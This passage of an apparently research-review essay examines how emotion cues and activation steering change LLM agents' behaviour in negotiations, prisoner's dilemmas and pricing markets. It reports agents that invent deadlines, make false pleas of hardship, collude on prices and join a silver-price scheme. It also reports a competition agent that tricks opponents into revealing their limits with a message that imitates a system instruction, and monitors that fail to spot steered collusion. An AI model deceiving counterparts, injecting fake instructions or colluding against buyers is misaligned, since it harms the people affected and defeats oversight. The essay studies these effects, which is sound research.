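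The buyer's savings rose from 18.1% to 41.5% when the setting for how randomly it moves between emotions was raised from 0.1 to 1.0, although the talks took longer. Elsewhere the paper describes the same kind of setting as controlling how randomly the model writes its replies. Under either description, the larger savings may come from unpredictability and have nothing to do with which emotions the buyer showed.

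The buyer's prompt combines emotional display with emotional state and bargaining strategy. It includes a primary emotion, an instruction to use "emotional tactics to influence seller", and a suggestion to open at around half of the asking price. In two of the sample dialogues, the buyer pleads poverty while bargaining for the same chandelier, listed at 120 dollars. In one, the buyer is tearful and sighs, opens at 60 dollars and pays 100. In the other, the buyer opens at 104 and pays 108. Two conversations are too few to prove anything, but a sad prompt could save the buyer money by leading it to open lower, even if the seller ignored the displayed emotion.

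A fair test would give the seller identical offers in every condition and change only the wording around them. The seller would also need to have no emotion of its own. Long and colleagues report that sellers had no emotional prompt, yet the seller's template includes a line for a "primary emotional state", and sellers in the dialogues sigh and express grief over the bikes and cars they are selling. They may have been mirroring the buyer.

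Some breakdowns look more like confusion than conflict. In one, a buyer offers 600 dollars for a road bike. The seller refuses and makes a lower "final" offer of 500. The buyer then thanks the seller for agreeing on 600. The negotiation counts as a failure, but emotion isn't needed to explain it.

The buyers' pleas also appear to be false. One buyer gets the price of a car cut from $3,000 to $2,500 after mentioning medical bills and a month without money for groceries. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that similar pleading worked on earlier models. Agents in NegotiationArena, a platform where language models bargain with each other, got better results when they pretended to be desperate. A fixed display of sadness did not sway Gemini, which suggests that at least some later models are harder to persuade this way.

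Long and colleagues worry more about the sellers, which invented deadlines and rival customers. They attribute these tactics to the evolutionary process, but that process changed only the buyers' emotions and rewarded only the buyers' savings. The tactics more likely come from how the models ordinarily play a salesperson.

The same group then studied debt collection, where the agent is the creditor and the debtor shows the emotion. With a debtor that displayed disgust, *EQ-Negotiator* (2025) raised a small model's success rate from 40% to 60% and cut a multiple that measures repayment time from 8.2 to 3.7. In *EmoMAS* (2026), several agents each recommend an emotion for the creditor, and a model picks one based on the debtor's mood and the stage of the talks. The system then updates its probabilities based on the outcome. *EmoDistill* (2026) continues this work on emotional skills for adversarial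 negotiation. Because the creditor adapts to the debtor, an improvement could come from reading emotion well rather than from displaying it.

### Warm agents reach more deals on slightly worse terms

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, a competition run from MIT in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions. The 451 agents, all built on GPT-4o-mini, held 180,098 negotiations. In the first round, they haggled over a used table. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair.

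GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests), so a prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

For the table and the chair, the measure of value claimed is how much better the price was than the agent's best alternative elsewhere, in dollars. An agent that reached no deal claimed nothing. In the contract negotiations, agents earned up to 3,500 points for the terms they secured, or 500 if the talks failed. Here is the change in an agent's own payoff for each 10 extra points of warmth or dominance, calculated from the study's regressions, with values that are not statistically significant in brackets:

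| Negotiation | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$1.20 | −$1.20 | (−$0.20) | (+$0.10) |
| Chair | +$0.60 | (−$0.20) | +$0.60 | +$0.80 |
| Employment | +22 points | −7 points | (+5 points) | +6 points |
| Rental | +45 points | −18 points | (−3 points) | (+2 points) |

Warm agents earned more overall in all four negotiations because they reached more deals. The terms of those deals were slightly worse for them, clearly so in three of the four negotiations. An agent gained more from its opponent's warmth than from its own. Ten points of warmth in the opponent were worth $2.70 to the agent in the table negotiation and $0.90 in the chair negotiation.

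In the employment contract, the average deal was worth about 2,140 points and walking away was worth 500. A 10-point increase in warmth lowered earnings per deal by 7 points but raised overall earnings by 22, which implies that the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose by about 1.6 percentage points. Warmth therefore raises earnings when walking away is worth much less than a deal. If walking away had been worth 1,900 points and the agents had bargained in the same way, the gain from extra deals would have roughly cancelled out the loss from lower earnings per deal.

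In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may stay in the negotiation even if the other side treats it coldly.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents from a negotiation competition. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, but so many opponents walked away that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. It did well at both. Many participants drew the wrong lesson from the first round, and on average their agents were less warm and more dominant in the final.

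These effects are small, with warmth and dominance together explaining 0.2% of the variation in value claimed for the chair and about 1% of the variation in points for the rental contract. The overall winner relied on careful written preparation before each negotiation. One of the agents best at claiming value used a tactic unrelated to emotion, tricking opponents into revealing their limits with a message that looked like a system instruction.

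Warmth was also not randomly assigned. People who wrote warm prompts may also have made their agents more willing to compromise, which would produce more deals at worse prices even if the display of warmth had no effect. The transcripts give some support to the idea that the display itself matters. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked their opponents more and used more positive language, and all three behaviors were associated with more deals. But agents also have more reason to thank each other when a conversation is going well.

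### Joy and regret in a prisoner's dilemma

De Melo and colleagues kept the partner's decision rule fixed while varying its facial expressions. Their models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. The instructions described the partner as a participant from an online pool, so the models had reason to think they were playing a person. Before the game, each model learned that the partner had scored as cooperative or competitive on a questionnaire, or that nothing was known about it.

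The partner followed one of two scripts. The generous script always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The extortionist script often exploited cooperation, but cooperated just enough to make it worth the model's while to continue, and never let the model come out ahead. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, without a caption:

| Outcome of the round | Cooperative faces | Competitive faces |
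|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | joy | regret |
| Partner exploits the model | regret | joy |
| Model exploits the partner | anger | anger |
| Both defect | neutral | neutral |

In a third condition, the face stayed neutral throughout. Anger appears in the same place in both expressive conditions, so any difference between them must come from what the partner seems to enjoy and regret. A model therefore has to read each face together with the result of the round.

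The first experiment used three models without extended reasoning, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with 702 games each. Cooperation was 54.6% with cooperative faces and 43.6% with competitive ones, but the analysis also included the human players, so these averages may not describe the models alone. The second experiment used three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, with 180 games each, and the faces had no overall effect on cooperation.

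The table gives partial eta squared for each influence, the measure used earlier for human players:

| Player | Partner's strategy | Reputation | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
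| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

The change between generations was largest in Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash responded far more strongly to faces than people did, and comparatively little to the partner's moves. Gemini 3 responded mostly to the partner's moves. Claude's response to faces was already slight, and GPT-4o's was modest.

Gemini 3 is also the only reasoning model whose overall cooperation still depended significantly on the faces (p = 0.039). With three models tested, one result at that level is weak evidence, though Gemini's behaviour in the last round supports it. For Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2, values of 0.009 and 0.011 are about what chance would produce in 180 games. The second experiment was only about a quarter as large as the first, so an effect as small as Claude 3.5's could have gone undetected.

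The reasoning models also had to explain every decision. De Melo and colleagues asked the older models for explanations only in games separate from the main ones, because explaining a choice can change it. Some of the drop in sensitivity could therefore come from having to explain each move. The newer models differ from the older ones in training and size as well as in reasoning.

### Reading a face without acting on it

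The faces changed the reasoning models' predictions about their partners but mostly did not change their decisions. After each round, every model rated how likely the partner was to cooperate next. The faces had a clear effect on the reasoning models' ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.102), slightly larger than in the first experiment (0.083).

De Melo and colleagues explain this by proposing that a reasoning model relies on the most informative cues, usually the partner's moves and reputation, and uses facial expressions when those cues conflict or provide little information. This would be sensible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a smile is twice as likely from a cooperative partner as from a competitive one. If a model puts the chance that its partner is cooperative at 50%, a smile raises that estimate to 67%. If ten rounds of good behaviour have already brought the estimate to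 95%, the same smile raises it only to about 97%, which is unlikely to change any decision.

In this experiment the faces also deserved less trust as the game went on, because the partner's script took no account of them. A generous partner with competitive faces looked regretful after every round of mutual cooperation and then cooperated again. An extortionist with cooperative faces looked sorry each time and went on exploiting. In one explanation, Claude 4.6 took a partner's regret as a sign of genuine remorse but defected anyway, because forgiving too early might invite more exploitation. (Such explanations may be written to fit a choice and needn't reveal what produced it.)

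Results from a second game suggest that the older models' sensitivity was partly indiscriminate. In the harmony game, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the partner's face, reputation and moves are irrelevant. The older models still reacted to the faces and cooperated only about 60% of the time. The reasoning models cooperated in every round. When the researchers set the reasoning effort to its minimum, they defected only once, so the improvement doesn't depend only on how long a model thinks.

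Several results fit the idea that faces matter most when other cues are weak. When a generous partner's reputation was unknown, GPT-5.2's play best matched unconditional cooperation if the partner's faces were cooperative or neutral. If the faces were competitive, its play best matched the vindictive rule of never forgiving a defection. Among six open models in a smaller version of the experiment, only Gemma 4 reacted significantly to faces, mainly when the partner's reputation was unknown. The other five may just have been poor at reading the pictures.

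The account still needs a direct test. De Melo and colleagues found that reasoning models generally ignored a partner's face when it conflicted with both the partner's reputation and its strategy, as the account predicts when those two stronger cues agree. A partner with a bad reputation that behaves generously would be a better test, because the account predicts that faces have a larger effect when reputation and behaviour conflict than when they match. De Melo and colleagues describe such an effect but report no statistical test of the difference.

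A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models may have followed a rule that ignores facial expressions. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionists, and either tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation best described their play in many conditions. Neither rule depends on the partner's face, so a model following one would look the same from outside as a model that assessed the face and found it uninformative.

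### The last round

Since defecting always pays more in the final round, a model that cares only about points should defect in round 20 whatever it expects from its partner. The models differed sharply here. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last round with a generous partner, with the three reputations combined:

| Player | Cooperative faces | Neutral faces | Competitive faces |
|---|---|---|---|
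| People | 64% | 43% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 73% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of these games and Claude 4.6 cooperated in all 90, even though the partner's face affected both models' predictions. With an unknown partner, GPT-5.2 rated the chance of cooperation at 0.74 on average after cooperative faces and 0.41 after competitive ones. Someone who knows an opponent runs on GPT-5.2 can expect it to defect in round 20, and someone who knows it runs on Claude 4.6 could defect in that round with little risk of losing points.

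Gemini 3 was the only reasoning model whose final choice depended on its partner's face. The face mattered most when Gemini knew nothing else about the partner. It then cooperated in 8 of 10 games with cooperative faces and 2 of 10 with competitive ones. When the partner had a bad reputation, those counts fell to 5 and 0. When the partner had a good reputation, the face made little difference. De Melo and colleagues write that Gemini always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, but their table shows that it did so in 26 of 30 games.

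Both Gemini models cooperated only slightly more with friendly faces than with neutral ones, and competitive faces reduced cooperation by a larger amount. People responded to the friendly faces but treated competitive ones much like neutral ones. A partner facing Gemini would therefore gain more by avoiding a competitive expression than by smiling.

### A cue to weigh and a disturbance inside the reasoner

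Reasoning models mostly discount a partner's emotion, yet Lin and colleagues found that emotion steering changed a model's choices more when the model wrote out its reasoning. These results are compatible because steering acts on the model itself, while a partner's emotion reaches it through the partner's messages.

A partner's facial expression is part of the input, so the model can compare it with the partner's last ten moves. If regret has never led to better behaviour, the model can give it little weight. More reasoning allows more such comparisons. Steering changes the activations that carry out the comparison. It adds no "anger" to the input that the model could check against the record, so more reasoning only gives the disturbance, emotional or not, more opportunities to change the result.

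The two studies also used very different models. Lin and colleagues steered small open ones, while de Melo and colleagues tested large commercial ones. A proper comparison would use one open model that can read faces. The model would play the same game either shown a competitive face or steered with an anger vector, each with and without written reasoning. If the explanation is right, reasoning should weaken the effect of the face and strengthen that of the vector.

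An emotional message may be both a cue and a disturbance to the model that reads it. Claude's emotion vectors respond to what the model reads, so a tearful message could shift a seller's activations as well as give it information. The sad sellers in *EvoEmo* might be an example, if their sadness came from the buyer's messages and not from the emotion line in their own prompt. Measuring the sellers' activations before and after each plea would help show whether a seller is judging the plea or has been put into a similar state by it.

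## Could affect-like states sustain or break collusion?

Collusion occurs when agents that should compete keep prices or terms above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. Colluding sellers cooperate in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma, but their customers are worse off. An affect-like state could therefore harm buyers by making sellers more cooperative, or help buyers by making sellers quarrel.

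Only one known experiment has put emotional states into an agent and measured whether it colludes, and the effect reversed depending on how long the state lasted. Several other studies show language models keeping prices high, but none manipulates emotion, so any link between their results and anger, fear or warmth is an inference.

### An agent asked to rig the silver price

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had the model Gemma 3 12B play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank, in a simulation built from chat logs in a real price-fixing lawsuit. Six times per run, a trader at UBS asks the agent to help push the price up or down. Some of the agent's clients have stop orders, which trade automatically once the price reaches a set level, so these clients lose money if someone deliberately moves the price there. The agent "goes along" if it trades in the direction UBS wants. Because the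 UBS trader's lines are scripted, the experiment can test whether an agent joins a scheme, but not whether two agents would keep one going.

In the first part, only UBS's wording changed. The agent went along with 5% of neutral requests, 25% of those that warned of shared losses, and 33% of those that also made the agent responsible for preventing the losses. Promises of shared gains had no clear effect. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, went along with 27% of neutral requests and showed no significant effect of wording in a smaller test. A warning about losses also gives the agent information about the stakes, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of emotion.

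The second part comes closer. Margolin gave Gemma long lists of phrases evoking loss ("We lost everything"), blame, gain or credit, and measured how each list changed the model's activations compared with a neutral document. Margolin then removed the list and added the difference back at twice its natural size. Automatic descriptions of the features that distinguished the lists included anxiety, blame, success and gratitude, which is a partial check on what the lists evoked. The loss state is perhaps closest to despair and the blame state to guilt.

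| State added | Sold at one direct request | Refused in words, whole runs | Went along, whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Random vector | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Loss | 9 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Blame | 9 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gain | 10 of 10 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Credit | 9 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

All four states, pleasant or unpleasant, made the agent join in the collusion when they were switched on for a single request. When left on for a whole run, the loss and blame states made the agent refuse every request and call it collusion, manipulation or a crime.

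The most likely explanation is that the agent reads its own earlier replies, so an agent that refuses the first request sees that refusal when the second one arrives. In a separate test without steering, replacing the agent's past messages with scripted agreement made it 14.6 percentage points more likely to go along. The single request came from a run where the agent had already watched other banks trade this way and had itself sold towards the clients' stop orders. The added state may have reinforced what the agent was already doing. Nobody has tried the same request on an agent without that history.

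The whole-run results are also much clearer for words than for trades. Agents in the loss or blame state made 2 trades in 60 requests, compared with 4 in 30 for agents with no state, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Those in the gain or credit state made 19 in 60, a borderline difference (p = 0.051). Each state had only five runs. In a further run, an agent in the loss state condemned UBS in 19 replies but still sold 500,000 ounces at each stop UBS named.

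None of these states is anger or fear, which seem the most relevant to a price war. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested a threat that might induce fear. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal that was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, the average price rose from 90.52 to 96.26 dollars. With only a warning that someone was monitoring the sellers' messages, the average was 86.24, but with both the warning and the threat it was 96.16.

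But the same message told sellers that management was scoring them on their average price. Even a calm agent would raise its price after reading that. The researchers didn't check for a fear-like state or test the scoring rule without the threat, so the result shows the effect of pressure but not whether anything like fear was involved.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can collude without anyone proposing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but could not send messages. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each unit cost 1 dollar. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) was about 1.47 dollars, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged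 about 1.93 dollars.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that lower prices usually sell more units. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The results held for the much newer GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same difference between the two versions in DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were lower overall. Under the second version, the average price fell below the competitive level.

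Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the plans that agents wrote for themselves between rounds. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. They then reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence, such as one advising against drastic price drops. This raised prices by about 4 cents, or roughly 5% of the monopolist's markup, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by the same amount.

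The researchers describe the agents as avoiding price cuts out of "fear" of retaliation (their quotation marks). Their experiment shows that a written plan affects the price. However, the inserted sentences advise against cutting prices, so an agent that simply followed the advice would behave the same way as a fearful one. Researchers could separate the effect of expressed worry from the effect of advice by inserting a sentence that expresses worry about a rival without recommending a price.

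Agents also write about price wars when they fail to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran similar markets with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, using prompts that specified how much to value future profit. Patient agents, those told to value it highly, priced 22% above the competitive level in markets with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Agents in the five-seller market still wrote that undercutting could start a price war, so such sentences don't reliably show whether a market is colluding.

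(All of these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47 dollars. If the demand settings stayed the same, the competitive price for five sellers would be about 1.31 dollars. Their final price of 1.51 would then be about 15% too high, and collusion would be less fragile than it looks. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms that chose how much to produce also kept prices 12 to 32% above the competitive level.)

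Differences between agents weakened collusion too. A patient agent paired with one that considered only the current round priced 10% above the competitive level. When both agents were patient but one couldn't see its rival's prices, they priced 7% above it. Both results fit the idea that collusion depends on a believable threat, because a future price war doesn't deter a short-sighted agent, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to start one.

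Researchers can also change prices by steering the agents. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers replayed each round to estimate how it affected later profits. They then built a steering vector from the difference between the model's reasoning in the 50 rounds that most promoted collusion and its reasoning in the 50 that most promoted competition. Without steering, two agents charged $1.67 on average. Steering them towards competition lowered this to $1.49, close to the competitive price of $1.47. Steering them towards collusion produced the strongest collusion in the study.

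Seven language models that read the steered agents' reasoning could not tell which way the researchers had steered. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) likewise concludes that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. A monitor that looks for angry or fearful words in a pricing agent's plans would probably miss such changes.

This vector comes from the agents' effects on profit, not from an emotion. It shows that changing activations can control a price, much as altruism vectors can control giving. An easy first step would be to measure its overlap with vectors for anger, fear and calm in the same model. If there is almost no overlap, emotion is unlikely to be a large part of what the vector changes.

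### How retaliation could hold a cartel together

This calculation is an illustration, not a finding about models. Suppose two sellers have the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma: 5 points each per round while both keep prices high, 7 for a seller that undercuts the other, and 3 each in a price war. The discount factor δ is the value of a point next round relative to a point now, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. After being undercut, a seller starts a permanent price war with probability *q* and otherwise does not retaliate. An angrier seller might have a higher *q*.

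A seller that keeps its price high forever earns 5/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts once and then returns to the high price, if the other lets it, expects

7 + δ × (3*q* + 5(1 − *q*)) / (1 − δ)

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

Keppo and colleagues derive the general form of this condition, where *q* is the probability that the rival detects the price cut. If retaliation is certain, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.5, the same as the 50% chance of another round that the vindictive rule required. If only one price cut in four provokes a price war, δ must be at least 0.8. A greater readiness to retaliate therefore allows less patient sellers to collude.

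Their version assumes no false alarms, but a seller's sales can also fall because of bad luck. Suppose that in each round there is a probability *ε* that a seller wrongly believes it has been undercut, and reacts as it would to a real cut. Collusion then ends with probability *εq* in each round and lasts 1/(*εq*) rounds on average. The condition on patience becomes slightly stricter, δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*(1 − 2*ε*)). With a false alarm in 2% of rounds, the results are:

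| Chance of retaliation (*q*) | Patience needed (δ) | Average rounds until a price war | Gain from colluding if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 50 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 100 | 18.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 200 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | – | none, because collusion fails |

The last column shows each seller's expected gain, in today's points, over a price war from the start. Without false alarms, the gain would be 20. A colluding seller does best with a partner that retaliates just often enough to deter cheating, because an angrier partner loses more profit by retaliating over misunderstandings, while a less angry one invites undercutting.

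How long a seller stays angry also matters. If every price cut triggers a two-round price war and there are no false alarms, collusion requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.62. This takes somewhat more patience than collusion under the threat of a permanent price war, but a misunderstanding leads to two bad rounds instead of the loss of all future profit. An apology that a rival believes could also limit the damage.

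Real pricing agents seem to retaliate much more gently than this. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, if a rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous round, a seller's price was on average about 1 cent lower under the instructions that led to the highest prices, and about 0.2 cents lower under the other instructions. These averages cover ordinary price changes, so they may understate the response to a blatant undercut. A seller that has lost customers to a rival is also a victim, and models punish unfairness far less readily as victims than as bystanders.

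Anger could also lead a seller to cheat first. Some models defected more in the prisoner's dilemma when prompted to be angry, and if an angry seller undercuts its rival unprovoked, it breaks the arrangement whatever its *q*. The effect of fear may depend on what the seller is afraid of. A seller that fears a price war has a reason to keep prices up, but one that fears being undercut has a reason to cut its price first.

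### Warmth towards a competitor

Warmth helps agents close honest deals in negotiation, and it could help sellers collude for the same reason. Suppose a seller values each point its rival earns at *θ* of its own points. If retaliation is certain and there are no false alarms, the condition for collusion becomes

δ ≥ (2 − 3*θ*)/(4 − *θ*)

With *θ* = 0, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.5. With *θ* = 0.2, it falls to about 0.37, because a warmer seller gets less satisfaction from taking its rival's customers.

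But more warmth can undermine the threat. Against a rival that defects, a seller gets 3 points by defecting too, or 2 by cooperating while its rival gets 7. If it weights the rival's points by *θ*, it prefers to cooperate when 2 + 7*θ* exceeds 3 + 3*θ*, which happens when *θ* is above ¼. A rival that knows this can undercut it without being punished. Two such sellers cooperate without a threat only once *θ* reaches ⅔.

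Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, estimated a similar weight on others' payoffs from the choices of agents built on Gemini Pro. The agents often reasoned about fairness and cooperated, but the weight dropped to near zero as soon as another agent broke the cooperative pattern. An agent that is warm toward others until one of them stops cooperating has little temptation to cheat and can still credibly threaten to retaliate, which would make it a good partner in a cartel.

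In one of the two games, firms chose how much to produce. The researchers count the firms' cooperation as good for welfare because their measure adds up only the agents' payoffs, but in a real market, firms that cooperate by producing less raise the price for buyers. The fairness in the agents' reasoning was also partly suggested to them. A sample prompt from the other game explains how cooperating would benefit everyone and advises the agent to punish a player that exploits it. The study supports the idea that concern for a rival can limit competition, but it doesn't show that warmth produces that concern, because the researchers didn't induce any emotion.

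The target of an agent's warmth also matters. In the metal market, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to compromise with buyers, and their average price was lower, at $88.63 against $91.44. This difference may have nothing to do with warmth, but a seller that cared about its customers as much as about its competitors would have a reason to leave a cartel.

### An experiment that would test this

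The market used by Fish and colleagues is a good starting point because its competitive and monopoly prices are known. The sellers would need to run on an open model that researchers can steer. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Build vectors for anger, fear, guilt, warmth and calm, and measure how far each one rises naturally when a seller reads that its rival has undercut it. Steer at that strength, and use random vectors of the same size as a control.
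2. Test each steered model alone, as a monopolist. If it can no longer find the profitable price, the steering has damaged its ability to set prices, and its behaviour in a duopoly would say little about collusion.
3. Run full markets of 300 rounds with no seller steered, one seller steered, and both steered. The main result is how far the average price in the last 50 rounds lies between 1.47 and 1.93 dollars.
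4. Save several runs in the middle, replace the rival's price with a deep one-round cut, and continue from the same point under each vector. The size and length of the response measure retaliation.
5. Repeat step 4 with the rival's price hidden and a random fall in demand instead of a cut. A price war after this is a response to a false alarm.

Steps 4 and 5 test every state on exactly the same history, which a comparison of full markets can't do. The full markets are also necessary because, in the silver experiment, a state that lasted one reply had the opposite effect from one that lasted a whole run. Also inducing the emotion through a story would show whether the results depend on steering.

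Tests of whether emotion affects collusion must keep the way agents receive information the same throughout. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full price history and named one price each round. Agents that read summaries and gave probabilities for a range of prices moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. Such differences could easily hide an effect of emotion.

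If anger works through retaliation, angry sellers should respond to a rival's real price cut with deeper or longer cuts than sellers steered with a random vector. Their prices should then stay higher than other sellers' when the rival's price is visible, and collapse more often when it is hidden. If anger just makes a model choose lower numbers, that would show up in the monopoly test.

The experiment would have to be large. Judging by the spread of prices among the unsteered 7-billion-parameter agents, about 15 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a shift as large as the one the competition vector caused. Detecting an effect of 4 cents, like that of the inserted sentences about price wars, would take 200 to 250 runs per condition.

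## What follows for systems in which many agents interact?

Some companies already let software agents make binding deals. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators for supplier contracts too numerous for staff to handle, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). For private buyers and sellers, the best evidence comes from experiments such as Project Deal, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings.

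In Project Deal, the model mattered more than the style of bargaining. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, one of which was real. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The tearful cowboy's agent paid $65 for the folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales, or on prices once the analysis accounted for higher asking prices.

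Employees rated both models' deals as equally fair, so people might also not notice if an affect-like state cost them two or three dollars a deal.

In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, how well an agent negotiated depended more on the model than on the instructions.

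### What quick concessions cost

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study, compared five models from 2025 in 15,000 simulated negotiations. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. Buyers had a secret maximum price and sellers a secret minimum. In 400 listings, the buyer's maximum was at least as high as the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 200, no price suited both, so the right outcome was no deal.

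If the seller's minimum is 60 dollars and the buyer's maximum is 100, they have 40 dollars to share, and a price of 70 gives the buyer three quarters of it. The table shows each model's average share when it reached a deal, and how often it reached one, in the 400 listings where a deal made sense:

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
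| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, got the smallest share and the fewest deals. On average, it raised its bid each round by 67% of the distance to its limit, compared with 47% for o3. With a limit of 100 dollars and a bid of 40, Flash would next bid about 80 and o3 about 68. Flash's talks also ended after the fewest rounds.

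An agent can sound warm without raising its bid, so this need not conflict with the finding that warm agents reach more deals. The evidence on concessions is also limited. It comes from one model, Flash, in one role, and Flash may have bargained badly for other reasons.

The researchers didn't induce any emotion, but their results give an idea of what would be at stake if emotional text made a buyer agent concede faster. The buyer could come across such text by chance, or receive it from other agents or from an opponent who knew what it reacted to.

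### A violent story before the shopping

In June 2026, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues published a test of emotional text unrelated to an agent's task in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, which SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought groceries in a simulated Walmart store with a budget of 27, 54 or 108 dollars. In 2,250 runs, the agent first read an account of a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, a physical attack or military combat, with 50 runs for each combination of model, budget and story. In another 450 runs, it first read a neutral text, such as a description of a legislature.

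The researchers scored how healthy each basket was on a scale from 0 to 1, without telling the agents. The violent stories lowered the score by 0.105 on average, while the neutral texts changed it by about 0.007. All three models chose less healthy baskets after the violent stories, and the drop ranged from 0.081 after the attack to 0.126 after the ambush.

The agents' choices moved by about a tenth of the scale. The effect sizes, between 1.07 and 2.05 standard deviations, would be extraordinary in people, but they are this large only because runs of the same model differ much less than people do. The figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.06.

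It is less clear that anything like anxiety caused the change. The violent stories were also more dramatic than the neutral ones, so an exciting story with a happy ending would have been a useful control. An agent could also have taken the story as information about the person it was shopping for, and buying comfort food for someone who has just survived a car crash is reasonable.

The angry stories that Ho and colleagues used had no reliable average effect on gambling. Their models were much smaller, but feedback may also matter. In the gambling task, the agent learns after every draw whether it won or lost, while nothing in the grocery task shows it that its basket is unhealthy. If feedback protects an agent, the feedback in a negotiation should protect it only partly, because the opponent's replies show whether an offer was too low but never whether it was too high.

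For a market with many agents, the most worrying result is that all three models moved in the same direction. Averaging over 100 baskets reduces random variation of 0.06 to about 0.006, but it does not reduce a shift of 0.105 that every agent shares. If thousands of purchasing agents read the same alarming news story, they might all make the same mistake even if they use models from different companies.

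### Alarm that spreads between agents

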